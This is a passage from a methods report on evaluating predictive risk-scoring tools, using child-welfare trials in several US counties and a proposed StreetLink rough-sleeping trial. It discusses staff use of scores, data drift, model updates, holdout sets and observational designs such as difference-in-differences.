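The trial also showed in unusual detail how staff use a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 video recordings of team meetings, which covered 207 reports. The teams that had the score were supposed to look at it only after an initial discussion and assessment, and then consider it in the final decision.

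When a very high or very low score matched what the team already thought, someone would remark on the agreement and they would move on. Scores in the middle frustrated them. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. Another team, unsure whether to investigate, looked up the score and found an 8, which didn't help them decide. Yet an 8 on this tool meant a low risk of removal, below 5%. The screen also showed the percentages, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. If StreetLink used a similar scale, its volunteers might also take the middle to mean an even chance.

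When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said that the model put too much weight on old history or on a particular risk such as alcohol, or that it did not take the new allegation into account. They were right that it left out the new allegation, but their other explanations were guesses, since some had not read the training materials and did not know which records the model used. Teams decided not to investigate two families with a score of 19, in one case because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

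Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details. A score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that the team should take its doubts about the child's cuts more seriously. The other report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned no new action because the agency already had an open report on the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a joint investigation.

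Scores and decisions were not significantly associated (p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirmation that scores rarely led teams to reconsider. This confirmation is weak, because the investigation rate in Larimer County was also unrelated to the score, yet the teams there may still have made better choices with the tool. The recordings also come from a single county early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

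### Time spent on each decision

Teams in the Douglas County recordings spent an average of 12.2 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40. They spent 3.1 minutes reviewing the family's history, 4.5 going through the new report and 2.8 on the initial discussion. The rest was presumably spent on the score, where there was one, and the final decision.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the trial's estimate of the time saved was about 5% per report. For a 12.2-minute discussion, that would be 37 seconds, or about three minutes over a typical meeting with five reports. A larger saving was unlikely because the teams reviewed the history before they saw the score.

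Discussions in Larimer County lasted 20 minutes on average and were one minute shorter with the score. This is also a 5% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 minutes shorter to 0.7 minutes longer. Grimon and Mills report no significant change in discussion time, one of their registered primary outcomes.

These figures exclude the wait for a meeting, which for most reports in Larimer County lasted until the next weekday in both groups. The tool could have lengthened that wait if teams had insisted on a score. The data took 12 to 14 hours to transfer overnight, so a report that arrived in the evening usually reached the morning meeting without a score. A delay like that would defeat the purpose of the tool at StreetLink.

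### Why the two trials differ

The trials differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| What the lottery assigned | Households | Each day's teams |
| Family reported again | Stays in its group | Goes through a new lottery |
| When the team saw the score | Before its main discussion | After an initial assessment |
| Later outcomes | Hospital visits, new reports, removals | New reports, foster care placements |

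The new lotteries in Douglas County would have made any long-term effect harder to detect. If a family is reported three times, the team in Larimer County sees a score all three times or never. In Douglas County, a family that starts with a score has one for two of the three reports on average, and a family that starts without a score has one for only one report. If the benefit is proportional to the share of reports with a score, comparing families by their first assignment would show only a third of the full effect, and detecting it would take nine times as many families. This could hide an effect on children's later lives, but it does not explain why teams so rarely changed their minds about the report they were reviewing.

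Low power could hide a change in decisions too. If half of the 207 transcribed reports came with a score, two changed decisions would be about 2% of them. Detecting a rise in the investigation rate from 30% to 32% takes about 8,400 reports in each group, by the formula in the section on sample size, even without allowing for clusters. The Larimer trial also had limited power. If the true effect on the harm index is 0.05 standard deviations, an identical trial would have only about an even chance of reaching p < 0.05, so a smaller or noisier trial that finds no significant effect does not contradict the Larimer result.

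The choice of outcome may matter most. In Larimer County, access to the score had no clear effect on the outcomes that the Douglas County researchers planned to study. The share of children reported again fell by 1.8 percentage points from 61% (standard error 2.0), and the share removed from home rose by 0.3 points from 3.5% (standard error 0.7). Without the hospital records, Grimon and Mills, like the Douglas County researchers, would have reported no detectable effect on the children.

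They argue that new reports are a poor measure of harm because a report depends on who happens to see the child. Reports from the police, which investigations often confirm, fell by 12.5% and reports from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change is significant. The fall in hospital visits may also have been partly luck. Another trial with hospital records would help settle the matter.

For anyone designing a tool, the most interesting difference between the trials is when the team saw the score. In Larimer County, a team member looked it up after somebody had read out the allegation, and the team then discussed what to do. In Douglas County, the team saw it when they already had a view to defend. If a score helps by directing attention to the right questions, the team has to see it before the discussion. This explanation of how a score helps fits both trials, but neither tested it. The evidence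 on use also differs, because the Larimer notes record whether a team looked at the score, while the Douglas transcripts record whether anyone changed their mind after seeing it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a third trial, whose results differed from those of the first two. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors there did respond to high scores. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, but some of that fall may reflect the extra placements, since children in foster care no longer live with the parents who might be reported.

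StreetLink could test the effect of timing by randomly assigning the volunteers on each shift to see the score either before they read an alert or only after they enter a provisional decision. It could also measure how often volunteers change their provisional decisions after seeing the score, and whether teams then find the people concerned.

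## How changing data can distort the results

StreetLink's outreach teams found the person after 26.5% of referrals in November 2018 and 30.7% in December, a relative rise of 16%. By February 2019 the found rate had fallen to 24.0%. The ranking tool did not exist yet, so it caused neither change. In a simple before-and-after study, a tool would have appeared to raise the found rate if introduced on 1 December and to lower it if introduced on 1 January.

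A significance test would not have shown what caused the rise from November to December. If each referral is treated as independent, the p-value is below 0.00001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify another. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would account for the season, but not for other changes. StreetLink made 8,867 referrals in January 2019 and 2,707 in January 2018, so its volunteers and the outreach teams were under very different pressure.

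Data drift is change over time in the cases, in how staff record them, or in the link between a case's features and its outcome.

### Seasons, new rules and outside events

A change in the mix of alerts can move the found rate even if nothing else changes. Suppose teams find 40% of the people whose alerts give an exact location and 15% of the others (these two figures are invented). If the share of exact alerts among referrals rises from 46% to 63%, the found rate rises from 26.5% to just under 31%. That increase is as large as the whole December rise.

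In winter, the link between an alert and its outcome may change too. MHCLG's *Impact evaluation of the Rough Sleeping Initiative 2018* (2019) notes that severe weather may push people into night shelters, onto friends' sofas or into more hidden places. The same description of a man in a doorway might then lead to a find on a mild night but not on a freezing one. A model trained only on mild nights would score that alert too high on freezing nights, whereas its scores would still be right if only the mix of alerts had changed.

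New recording rules can change the found rate even if outreach teams find just as many people. Suppose 1,000 referrals lead to 265 finds, a found rate of 26.5%, and local services never report back on 130 of the referrals, in line with the 13% that Moisl and colleagues found for England. If StreetLink stopped counting the unanswered referrals, the found rate would rise to 265 ÷ 870, or 30.5%. StreetLink changed how it collected data in December 2017, so a study that included months before and after the change might have compared two different measures.

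Sometimes a whole profession changes a definition. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers tested them against the new one.

Outside events are harder to plan for. In July 2018 the government allocated £30 million to the 83 local authorities in England with the most rough sleeping. According to MHCLG, the programme provided 500 staff and more than 1,750 bed spaces in its first year. StreetLink's found rate rose from 25.2% in July to 28.1% in October. The new staff may have helped, but the season was changing too, and the two effects can't be separated using monthly figures. In a trial that randomised areas, the arms would, on average, receive equal shares of such money. If StreetLink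 had instead given the tool to the areas with the most rough sleeping, it would have chosen the same areas that received the money.

### When the model changes during the study

StreetLink's developers planned to retrain their models at reasonable intervals, so a year-long trial could easily include two or three versions. Suppose the first version raises the share of alerts that lead to a find by four percentage points and the second has no effect. A trial that uses each version for half the time will show a gain of two points, which is wrong for both.

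A new version of the model can also change the service without being more or less accurate. Suppose StreetLink automatically refers alerts that score above 0.60, and 5% of alerts do. If the retrained model scores every alert slightly higher, 12% might score above the same cut-off, and outreach teams would receive more than twice as many referrals that no volunteer had checked.

A service that relies on a language model running on a vendor's computers may not control when the version changes. StreetLink might use such a model to judge whether a description is good enough to find someone by. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one version may not apply to the next, even for similar tasks.

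Researchers disagree about how large a change must be to count as a new tool. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats every change to any component as a new version. By that standard, a system that remembers the cases it has read becomes a new version after each one. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, argue that not every software update creates a new intervention, because a tutoring system may give the same kind of feedback after its underlying model changes. StreetLink could log every change as a new version and decide before the trial which versions to pool. A version with a new font on the volunteers' screen could reasonably be pooled with the old one, but a version with a retrained model should not be.

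Evaluators should not judge an update by comparing outcomes before and after it. An update on 1 January 2019, for example, would have coincided with a 4.5-point fall in the found rate. Fosset and colleagues suggest the parametric g-formula, a statistical method that models how cases and outcomes change over time and then simulates what would have happened under the old version. The accuracy of its estimate depends on the accuracy of those models. Randomising between the two versions during the same period is safer. A platform trial does this, with evaluators adding new versions as extra arms and dropping old ones under rules set beforehand.

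Another option is to run a short trial of each version. Harrison and colleagues tested an AI tutor in English secondary schools for four weeks and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). However, 33% of the control group and 28% of the tutored group did not take the final test, so differences in who dropped out could explain some of the gain. In four weeks, the StreetLink protocol would complete only one pair of blocks, which is far too few.

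*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make repeated trials cheaper. Evaluators reuse the earlier trial's results for cases that both the old and new versions of a model rate as high-risk, then recruit mainly cases that only the new version rates as high-risk. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this reduced recruitment by 46.6%.

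The saving depends on how much the two versions of the model agree. In six pairs of medical models, the older model had also picked between 2.5% and 64.8% of the newer model's top 5%. The overlap was smallest when the older model predicted breast density and the newer one predicted cancer. The method also assumes that the population is stable and that staff follow the model. StreetLink's volunteers can ignore a score, and its found rate can change by four percentage points in a month, so last winter's result might be a poor substitute for a new one.

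### When the tool changes its own data

At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, staff used a model to decide which older patients to assess first for delirium. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* that the share of assessed admissions with delirium rose from 4.6% to 17.1%. Staff had previously assessed every eligible patient, but with the model they started with those at high risk. This changed which patients were in the denominator, so some rise was almost certain if the model worked at all.

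The number of recorded cases also rose, from 184 to 519 in periods of equal length, although staff assessed fewer admissions. The new denominator cannot explain this increase. However, the two periods were five years apart and the later patients were sicker. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences of this kind, but a comparison over so long a gap is still weak evidence about the tool.

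Staff may also record outcomes more fully for cases with high scores. Suppose outreach teams find 300 people per 1,000 referrals both with and without the tool. In the control group, some teams forget to report, so the records show only 255 of these finds. With the tool, StreetLink's staff chase reports on high-scoring referrals, so the records show 285. The tool appears to have raised the found rate by three percentage points.

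Retraining can build the effects of acting on a model's scores into the next model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of these women then develop the condition. A model retrained on their records would give similar women low scores, and doctors who trusted those scores might stop giving such women aspirin.

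Suppose a group of people has a 50% risk of harm without help and a 10% risk with it. A service helps a share of the group equal to the model's score for the group, and the developers retrain the model after each round.

| Round | Score | Share helped | Share who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 36% |

The score settles at about 36%. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, Perdomo and colleagues established in 2020 the conditions under which repeated retraining settles in this way. Once the score has settled, the predictions look accurate, but the service helps only 36% of the group, although half would come to harm without help.

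At StreetLink, the feedback would probably work in the opposite direction. Suppose alerts from parks and car parks are equally promising, but the model scores parks higher. Volunteers then read park alerts sooner, and teams find 25% of the people reported in parks and 15% of those reported in car parks. The next model will learn that park alerts are more promising, although the tool caused the whole difference.

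This could happen even if the model isn't retrained. Its features include the number of people found within 50 metres to 10 kilometres of an alert, over periods as short as a week. If teams reach a park sooner and find more people there, the next week's alerts from that park may score higher.

Wilde and colleagues expected that using the models would help fill the gaps in StreetLink's outcome data. This is plausible for high-scoring alerts that volunteers used to turn down. But the gaps could grow for low-scoring alerts, because volunteers might refer even fewer of them than before.

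### What a control group can fix

A concurrent control group removes the effect of changes common to both arms. Suppose a tool always adds exactly two percentage points to StreetLink's actual found rate and does not change which alerts become referrals. The table shows the effect that two kinds of study would estimate, depending on when StreetLink introduced the tool.

| Tool introduced | Month before | First month with the tool | Before-and-after estimate | Control group, same month | Estimate with a control group |
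|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 26.5% | 32.7% | +6.2 points | 30.7% | +2 points |
| 1 January | 30.7% | 28.2% | −2.5 points | 26.2% | +2 points |
| 1 February | 26.2% | 26.0% | −0.2 points | 24.0% | +2 points |

With no control group, the same tool looks excellent in December, harmful in January and useless in February.

A control group does not help if staff record outcomes differently in the two arms, as in the example of the chased reports. The evaluation of the government's £30 million programme faced a similar risk. Local authorities can count people sleeping rough on one night or estimate the number. Between 2017 and 2018, 23% of the funded areas switched from an estimate to a count, compared with 11% of the comparison areas. If counts tend to give lower numbers, the funded areas would appear to improve more. MHCLG concluded that the switches did not account for the fall in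 rough sleeping in the funded areas. In a letter sent in response, *Rough Sleeping Initiative evaluation*, the Office for Statistics Regulation suggested examining the question further.

The effect itself can also change, even with a control group. The trial of mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, when monthly jail bookings were about 40% lower than before. In a before-and-after study, much of that fall might have looked like an effect of the outreach. The trial avoided this mistake because the pandemic affected both groups. But if police had stopped booking people for minor offences, and outreach was best at preventing those bookings, the outreach would have had less left to prevent.

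To check, the researchers divided the highest-risk tier into people who entered the trial before October 2019 and people who entered later.

| Outcome | Effect, entered before October 2019 | Effect, entered later |
|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | +9.8 points (p = 0.03) | +11.3 points (p = 0.05) |
| Entered one of its programmes | +0.5 points (p = 0.89) | +8.3 points (p = 0.10) |
| Ambulance call-out | −5.8 points (p = 0.17) | +2.5 points (p = 0.66) |
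| Arrest | −7.3 points (p = 0.14) | −3.7 points (p = 0.50) |
| New jail booking | −5.4 points (p = 0.37) | −1.7 points (p = 0.82) |
| Days in jail | −11.0 days (p = 0.24) | −9.4 days (p = 0.39) |

The estimates are far too imprecise to support the theory, although the falls in arrests, bookings and days in jail look larger for the people who entered earlier, which would fit it. For bookings, the effects in the two periods differ by 3.7 points, but the published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference from about −15 to +23 points, so the outreach could have worked much worse or much better during the pandemic. None of the six differences between the periods is close to significant, with p-values of about 0.2 or more.

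The division is also blurred because everybody's year of follow-up overlapped with the pandemic. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* acknowledges the lack of statistical power. It mentions that the crisis team replaced door knocks with letters during the pandemic, but this probably affected few people in the table, since the last of them entered the trial in January 2020. It also reports a significant fall in ambulance call-outs before the pandemic (p = 0.03) after combining the two higher tiers. One significant result is weak evidence when there are so many possible combinations of tier, period and outcome.

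### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard against a changing model is to freeze it for the whole trial, as the StreetLink protocol does. The model may then become out of date, and any improvements have to wait, but this is probably acceptable for a trial of about six months.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues against freezing systems built on language models, because users and their habits change even if the model does not, and because such systems can improve through use. It proposes testing the whole system, including its updates. With a control group, such a trial can show whether using the tool and continuing to update it is worthwhile. It is less useful to a manager who wants to know whether the current version works.

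If the model has to change, the service should keep a log of the changes. The Evaluation Task Force asks evaluators to specify which AI model the service used and how. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes a more detailed log for a system that matches patients to clinical trials. That log records the settings and the versions of the code, prompt and language model. A log will miss changes that a vendor does not announce. StreetLink could detect many of these by running the same 200 old alerts through the system every morning and checking whether the scores had changed.

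Fosset and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which updates are allowed and when to return to the previous version. In their example, an updated model first goes through a seven-day shadow run. At StreetLink, a run that short would reveal obvious faults in the scores, but many outcomes would still be missing because local services had ten days to report.

Outcome data from outside the tool protect against uneven recording, as the hospital records did in Larimer County. In London, StreetLink could use CHAIN, a shared database of people whom outreach teams see sleeping rough. However, alerts seldom include a name, so matching them to the database would be slow and uncertain. CHAIN's figures also depend on how much outreach takes place. Tudor (2019), of the housing ministry, wrote to the statistics regulator that an area without an outreach team may appear to have fewer people sleeping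 rough than a neighbour with one. If the tool led some areas to send out more teams, CHAIN could show more rough sleeping there. A cheaper check would be to phone the local teams about a random sample of 100 referrals from each arm and compare their answers with StreetLink's records.

Evaluators should also compare the arms within each period and for each version of the model, then combine the results. The estimate for a version used for a quarter of the trial will have a margin of error about twice that for the whole trial. In the StreetLink protocol, the two-week tool and control blocks run one after the other. The lottery makes the comparison fair on average over many pairs, but the result from a single pair with one block before 1 December and one after could be wrong by several points. Any update should therefore happen between pairs.

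Regular checks can give early warning of drift, but too many will produce false alarms. Testing all 270 of the StreetLink model's features every week at the 5% level would raise about 13 false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. It would be more useful to track a few measures, such as the share of missing reports in each arm and the gap between predicted and actual finds. That gap should be measured on control referrals, because the scores may affect outcomes in the tool group. As Fosset and colleagues point out, a model can remain accurate after staff have stopped acting on it, and a less accurate one can still be useful if staff know when to ignore it. A warning is therefore a reason to investigate, and only a comparison with a control group can show whether the tool still helps.

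### A permanent group without the tool

After a successful trial, a service could keep handling a small random share of cases without the tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call these cases a holdout set and propose training each new model only on them, since the scores have not influenced their outcomes. Training on cases that received a score but no extra help would not be enough, because staff chose which ones to help.

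If the group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many people will miss the benefit of the tool. For N cases, of which n are in the group, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost of handling a case without the tool and k₂(n) is the average cost with a model trained on n cases. Suppose StreetLink has 40,000 alerts and counts the cost in people whom teams would have found with a perfect model. Suppose also that k₁ is 0.02 and k₂(n) is 20/n.

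| Alerts in the group | People missed in the group | People missed elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| 6,300 | 126 | 107 | 233 |
| 15,000 | 300 | 33 | 333 |

The best group size here is about 6,300 alerts, or 16% of the total. With four times as many alerts in total, the group would need to be only twice as large. The real values of k₁ and k₂ would be hard to estimate, and k₁ in particular should come from a trial.

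StreetLink could also use the same group to check whether the tool still works. If the group contained 5% of 40,000 alerts a year, StreetLink could estimate the tool's effect on the share of alerts that lead to a find to within about 1.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the loss of a large benefit but not a small one. As in a trial, the alerts in the group would need their own share of the volunteers' time.

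Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding a useful score looks ethically doubtful, but reply that unless one group goes without scores, errors in the updated model affect everyone. Their proofs assume that a more accurate score leads directly to better outcomes, which nobody has shown for StreetLink. They also accept that some services cannot leave even one person without a score. StreetLink could reduce the risk by keeping urgent alerts out of the group without scores, as the trial protocol does.

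Volunteers may still apply what they have learned from the scores to alerts that have no score. They would also still choose which of these alerts become referrals, so the selective labels problem would remain unless StreetLink referred some of them at random.

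## Observational studies of tools already in use

Services often start using a ranking tool without running a trial. In August 2016, Allegheny County's child protection hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives reports of suspected maltreatment a risk score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county decided against a randomised trial mainly for practical reasons. Evaluators of a tool introduced this way have to rely on the comparisons its launch makes possible. Comparing one service with its own past is usually the weakest option. Adding a second group that never got the tool makes the comparison stronger, and if an accident or a fixed rule decides which cases get the tool, the comparison can come close to random assignment.

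In Allegheny County, hotline workers called screeners recommend whether to send an investigator, and their supervisors make the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse, so the tool's score can influence decisions only on other reports, most of which allege neglect. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, but supervisors can override it and often did. In the first two years, staff investigated only 61% of the children covered by the default, compared with 31% of those with low scores.

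### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares a service's results after a launch with a projection of its earlier trend. In the simplest version, evaluators fit the following equation to monthly figures.

outcome in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (months since launch) + error

Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the launch, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The tool's estimated effect is an immediate jump of c, plus d for every month since the launch. The key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the tool.

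The result can depend heavily on that assumption. In an invented example, the share of reports that staff investigate falls steadily from 50% to 41% over the 19 months before a launch, then stays at 41% for 18 months. The average falls from 45.5% to 41%, so a simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the tool reduced investigations. But the old trend would have reached 32% by the final month, so an interrupted time series suggests that the tool had by then raised the rate by nine percentage points.

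Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children named in neglect reports in Allegheny County between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 named between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the tool gave no score if the county had no earlier record of any child in the report. They also used data from August 2013 onwards to allow for a change in state law at the end of 2014.

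| Outcome | Change after the launch |
|---|---|
| Investigated children who needed further action, or whom somebody reported again within two months | Rose at first, then partly faded |
| Children not investigated whom nobody reported again within two months | May have fallen slightly, mostly at ages 4 to 6 |
| Share of children investigated | Stopped falling |
| Consistency between 11 experienced screeners | No clear change |

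The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the tool had not increased the rate of investigation, because the average rate was lower after the launch than before. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool and the policies introduced with it had halted a decline in that rate. Both descriptions fit the data. The rate had begun to fall as reports increased, after the new law required more people to make them. If the number of reports had levelled off by 2017, the decline might have ended without the tool.

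The first outcome in the table is the main evidence that the tool helped. Investigators do not see the score, so they cannot decide that a family needs help just because the score is high. The outcome is weaker evidence because it also counts new reports. If an investigator finds no reason to act and somebody reports the child again a month later, the measure counts the decision to investigate as correct, although the investigation may have failed. The county later stopped training the model to predict new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious maltreatment, according to its research review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

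Another sudden change at the time of launch can make an interrupted time series unreliable, and Allegheny County made two. It gave screeners a larger role in recommending decisions, and it lowered the age below which a child in the home meant a visit was required before a decision, from 7 to 4. One check is whether an effect is concentrated in the group that the other change affected. The apparent rise in new reports was concentrated among children aged 4 to 6, the group that had lost the required visit, so the home-visit rule is a more likely explanation than the score. The larger role for screeners affected every age group, so no similar check can separate its effect from the tool's.

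### Difference-in-differences

Adding a group that did not get the tool removes the effect of changes that both groups share. Suppose StreetLink gives the tool to some areas in November. The table shows figures, also invented, for the number of people found per 100 alerts.

| | October | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with the tool | 14 | 19 | +5 |
| Areas without it | 18 | 21 | +3 |

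The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (change with the tool) − (change without it) = (19 − 14) − (21 − 18) = 2

Looking only at the areas with the tool would give a gain of five, and comparing the two groups only in December would give a loss of two. The gap of four between the groups in October does not bias the estimate because the subtraction removes it. Evaluators could therefore compare London with the rest of England despite their different found rates, provided the gap between them would have stayed the same without the tool.

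This key assumption is called parallel trends. Evaluators check whether the two groups moved together before the launch. Passing this check is reassuring but doesn't prove that they would have kept moving together without the tool. The result also depends on whether the groups are assumed to change by the same amount or by the same proportion. If winter raises every area's rate by a sixth, rather than by three people per 100 alerts, the areas with the tool would have reached 16.3 per 100 without it, and its effect is 2.7.

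A second evaluation of the Allegheny tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), used abuse reports as a comparison group because the score plays no part in the decision to investigate them. The share of children removed from home within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points for neglect reports and by 1.5 points for abuse reports. The tool might explain the additional 1.2-point fall for neglect reports.

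That figure is weak evidence. The evaluation compared children reported from October 2019 to March 2021 with children reported before August 2016. The periods were more than three years apart, and the later one included the first year of COVID-19. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the pandemic or other policy changes. They had also expected investigators to accept a larger share of the investigated children for services, but the share fell by eight percentage points. The share also fell for abuse reports, so the tool was probably not the only cause.

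### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used difference-in-differences to test whether the tool had changed the disparity in how the county treated Black and White children. They studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to September 2019, comparing reports involving at least one Black child with reports involving White children and no Black children. Because the tool applied to both groups, the design measures its effect on the gap between them, not on either group's own rate.

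Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points (standard error 0.7), or about 31%. Among reports with the same score and similar recorded characteristics, the gap was initially 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. It narrowed most at scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. These are roughly the scores that trigger the default to investigate, and investigations increased mainly in this group. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed partly because staff investigated more White families at high risk.

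Rittenhouse and colleagues then looked at whether the county removed any child in the report from home within three months. For this outcome they could add abuse reports as a second comparison. The table shows how many percentage points more common removal was in reports involving a Black child, based on their preferred model.

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect reports | 3.5 | 1.7 | −1.8 |
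| Abuse reports | 2.6 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Difference in the changes | | | −1.7 |

A fall of 1.7 points would be almost half of the original gap for neglect reports. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate without abuse reports, a fall of 1.9 points, is much more precise, but it depends on the stronger assumption that nothing else changed the racial gap.

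The tests of earlier trends are only partly reassuring. The quarterly racial gap in investigations was noisy but had no consistent trend before the launch. It was already unusually small in April to June 2016, the last full quarter before the tool. The yearly gap fell sharply in 2016, but seven months of that year came before the launch, so part of the drop probably did too. The overall gap later widened again, but the narrowing lasted among high-scoring reports, which is better evidence for an effect of the default. The county had deleted records of abuse reports from before 2015, leaving only 19 months before the launch to check whether those reports followed a similar trend.

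Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened or investigated reports. But the 2019 evaluation describes two changes that accompanied the launch, the new home-visit rule and the larger role for screeners. Abuse reports cannot correct for either change, because screeners must investigate them. The changes would bias the results only if they affected Black and White families differently, but the study cannot rule that out.

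Apparent misses, meaning neglect reports that staff did not investigate but that involved a child the county removed within six months, also became less common after the launch. They fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of neglect reports for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, since the county investigates every abuse report and those reports therefore could not serve as one.

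Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a data analytics company. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but a reanalysis by researchers with no stake in the tool would be valuable, and the county accepts requests for the data.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

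A technical fault sometimes determines who gets the tool. In a large county in the western United States, teams of child protection workers met in the morning and afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. From December 2021, they could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon, because the case management system could not display it then. If reports reached the two sessions more or less by chance, comparing the sessions would be nearly as good as assigning the tool at random.

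Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied the county using about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. Their main regressions use far fewer records, either about 22,800 or 6,845. They conclude that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports without increasing investigations of high-risk ones.

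The published figures show how fragile this conclusion is. They include four simple comparisons of the share of cases that teams chose to investigate.

| Comparison | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon and morning sessions after the launch | 37% | 48% | +11 points |
| Cases after the launch, by whether the team used the score | 39% | 46% | +7 points |
| 22,792 cases, by whether the score was available | 47% | 44% | −4 points |
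| 6,845 cases, by whether the team used the score | 52% | 45% | −6 points |

Even the direction of the effect depends on which cases are compared. It is better to compare cases by whether teams had access to the score than by whether they used it, because teams could choose to consult it for the cases they found hardest. In the model with the most adjustments, access to the score reduced investigations of very-low-risk cases by 3.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 0.8. For high-risk cases, the same model implies a rise of about five points, which doesn't fit the conclusion that only decisions on low-risk reports changed.

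Haim and Vaithianathan also report a shift towards the less intrusive of the county's two kinds of investigation, but the overall figures do not show one. Of the cases that teams investigated, about 70% went to the less intrusive track when the score was unavailable and 68% when it was available.

The main threat to the study is that morning and afternoon cases may have differed from the start. A supervisor assigned reports to sessions, and on quieter days the morning teams could pass unfinished reports to the afternoon teams. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but 18% of afternoon cases were in the highest risk band, compared with 16% of morning cases. Medical staff had reported 18% of the afternoon cases and 15% of the morning ones. These differences are small, but the score does not take the new allegation into account, so the sessions could have had similar scores and very different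 allegations.

The 11-point gap in investigation rates after the launch would not be evidence that the tool had an effect if the morning rate had also been 11 points higher before December 2021, when neither session had the score. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would account for an earlier gap. But according to the paper's limitations section, that design was impossible because the county's timestamps were unreliable and the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period before and after the launch.

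The paper also says that the effects faded over time, even as teams used the score more. Workers may have learned what the score would be or begun to ignore it, or the predictions may have become less accurate. The paper gives no separate estimates for earlier and later months, so readers cannot judge how large the fading was. Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny tool, also wrote the methodology report for the one in Douglas County, Colorado. The paper does not say who built the tool it studies.

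### Wrong scores on the screen

Until February 2019, a fault in the Allegheny system gave the model some wrong information, often by replacing a number in a family's history with zero, so some reports appeared with the wrong score. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct history in the county's database. The developers later calculated what the scores should have been.

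This accident can help show how much staff rely on a score. If they follow it blindly, two reports shown with the same score should be equally likely to be investigated, even if their correct scores differ. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found instead that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

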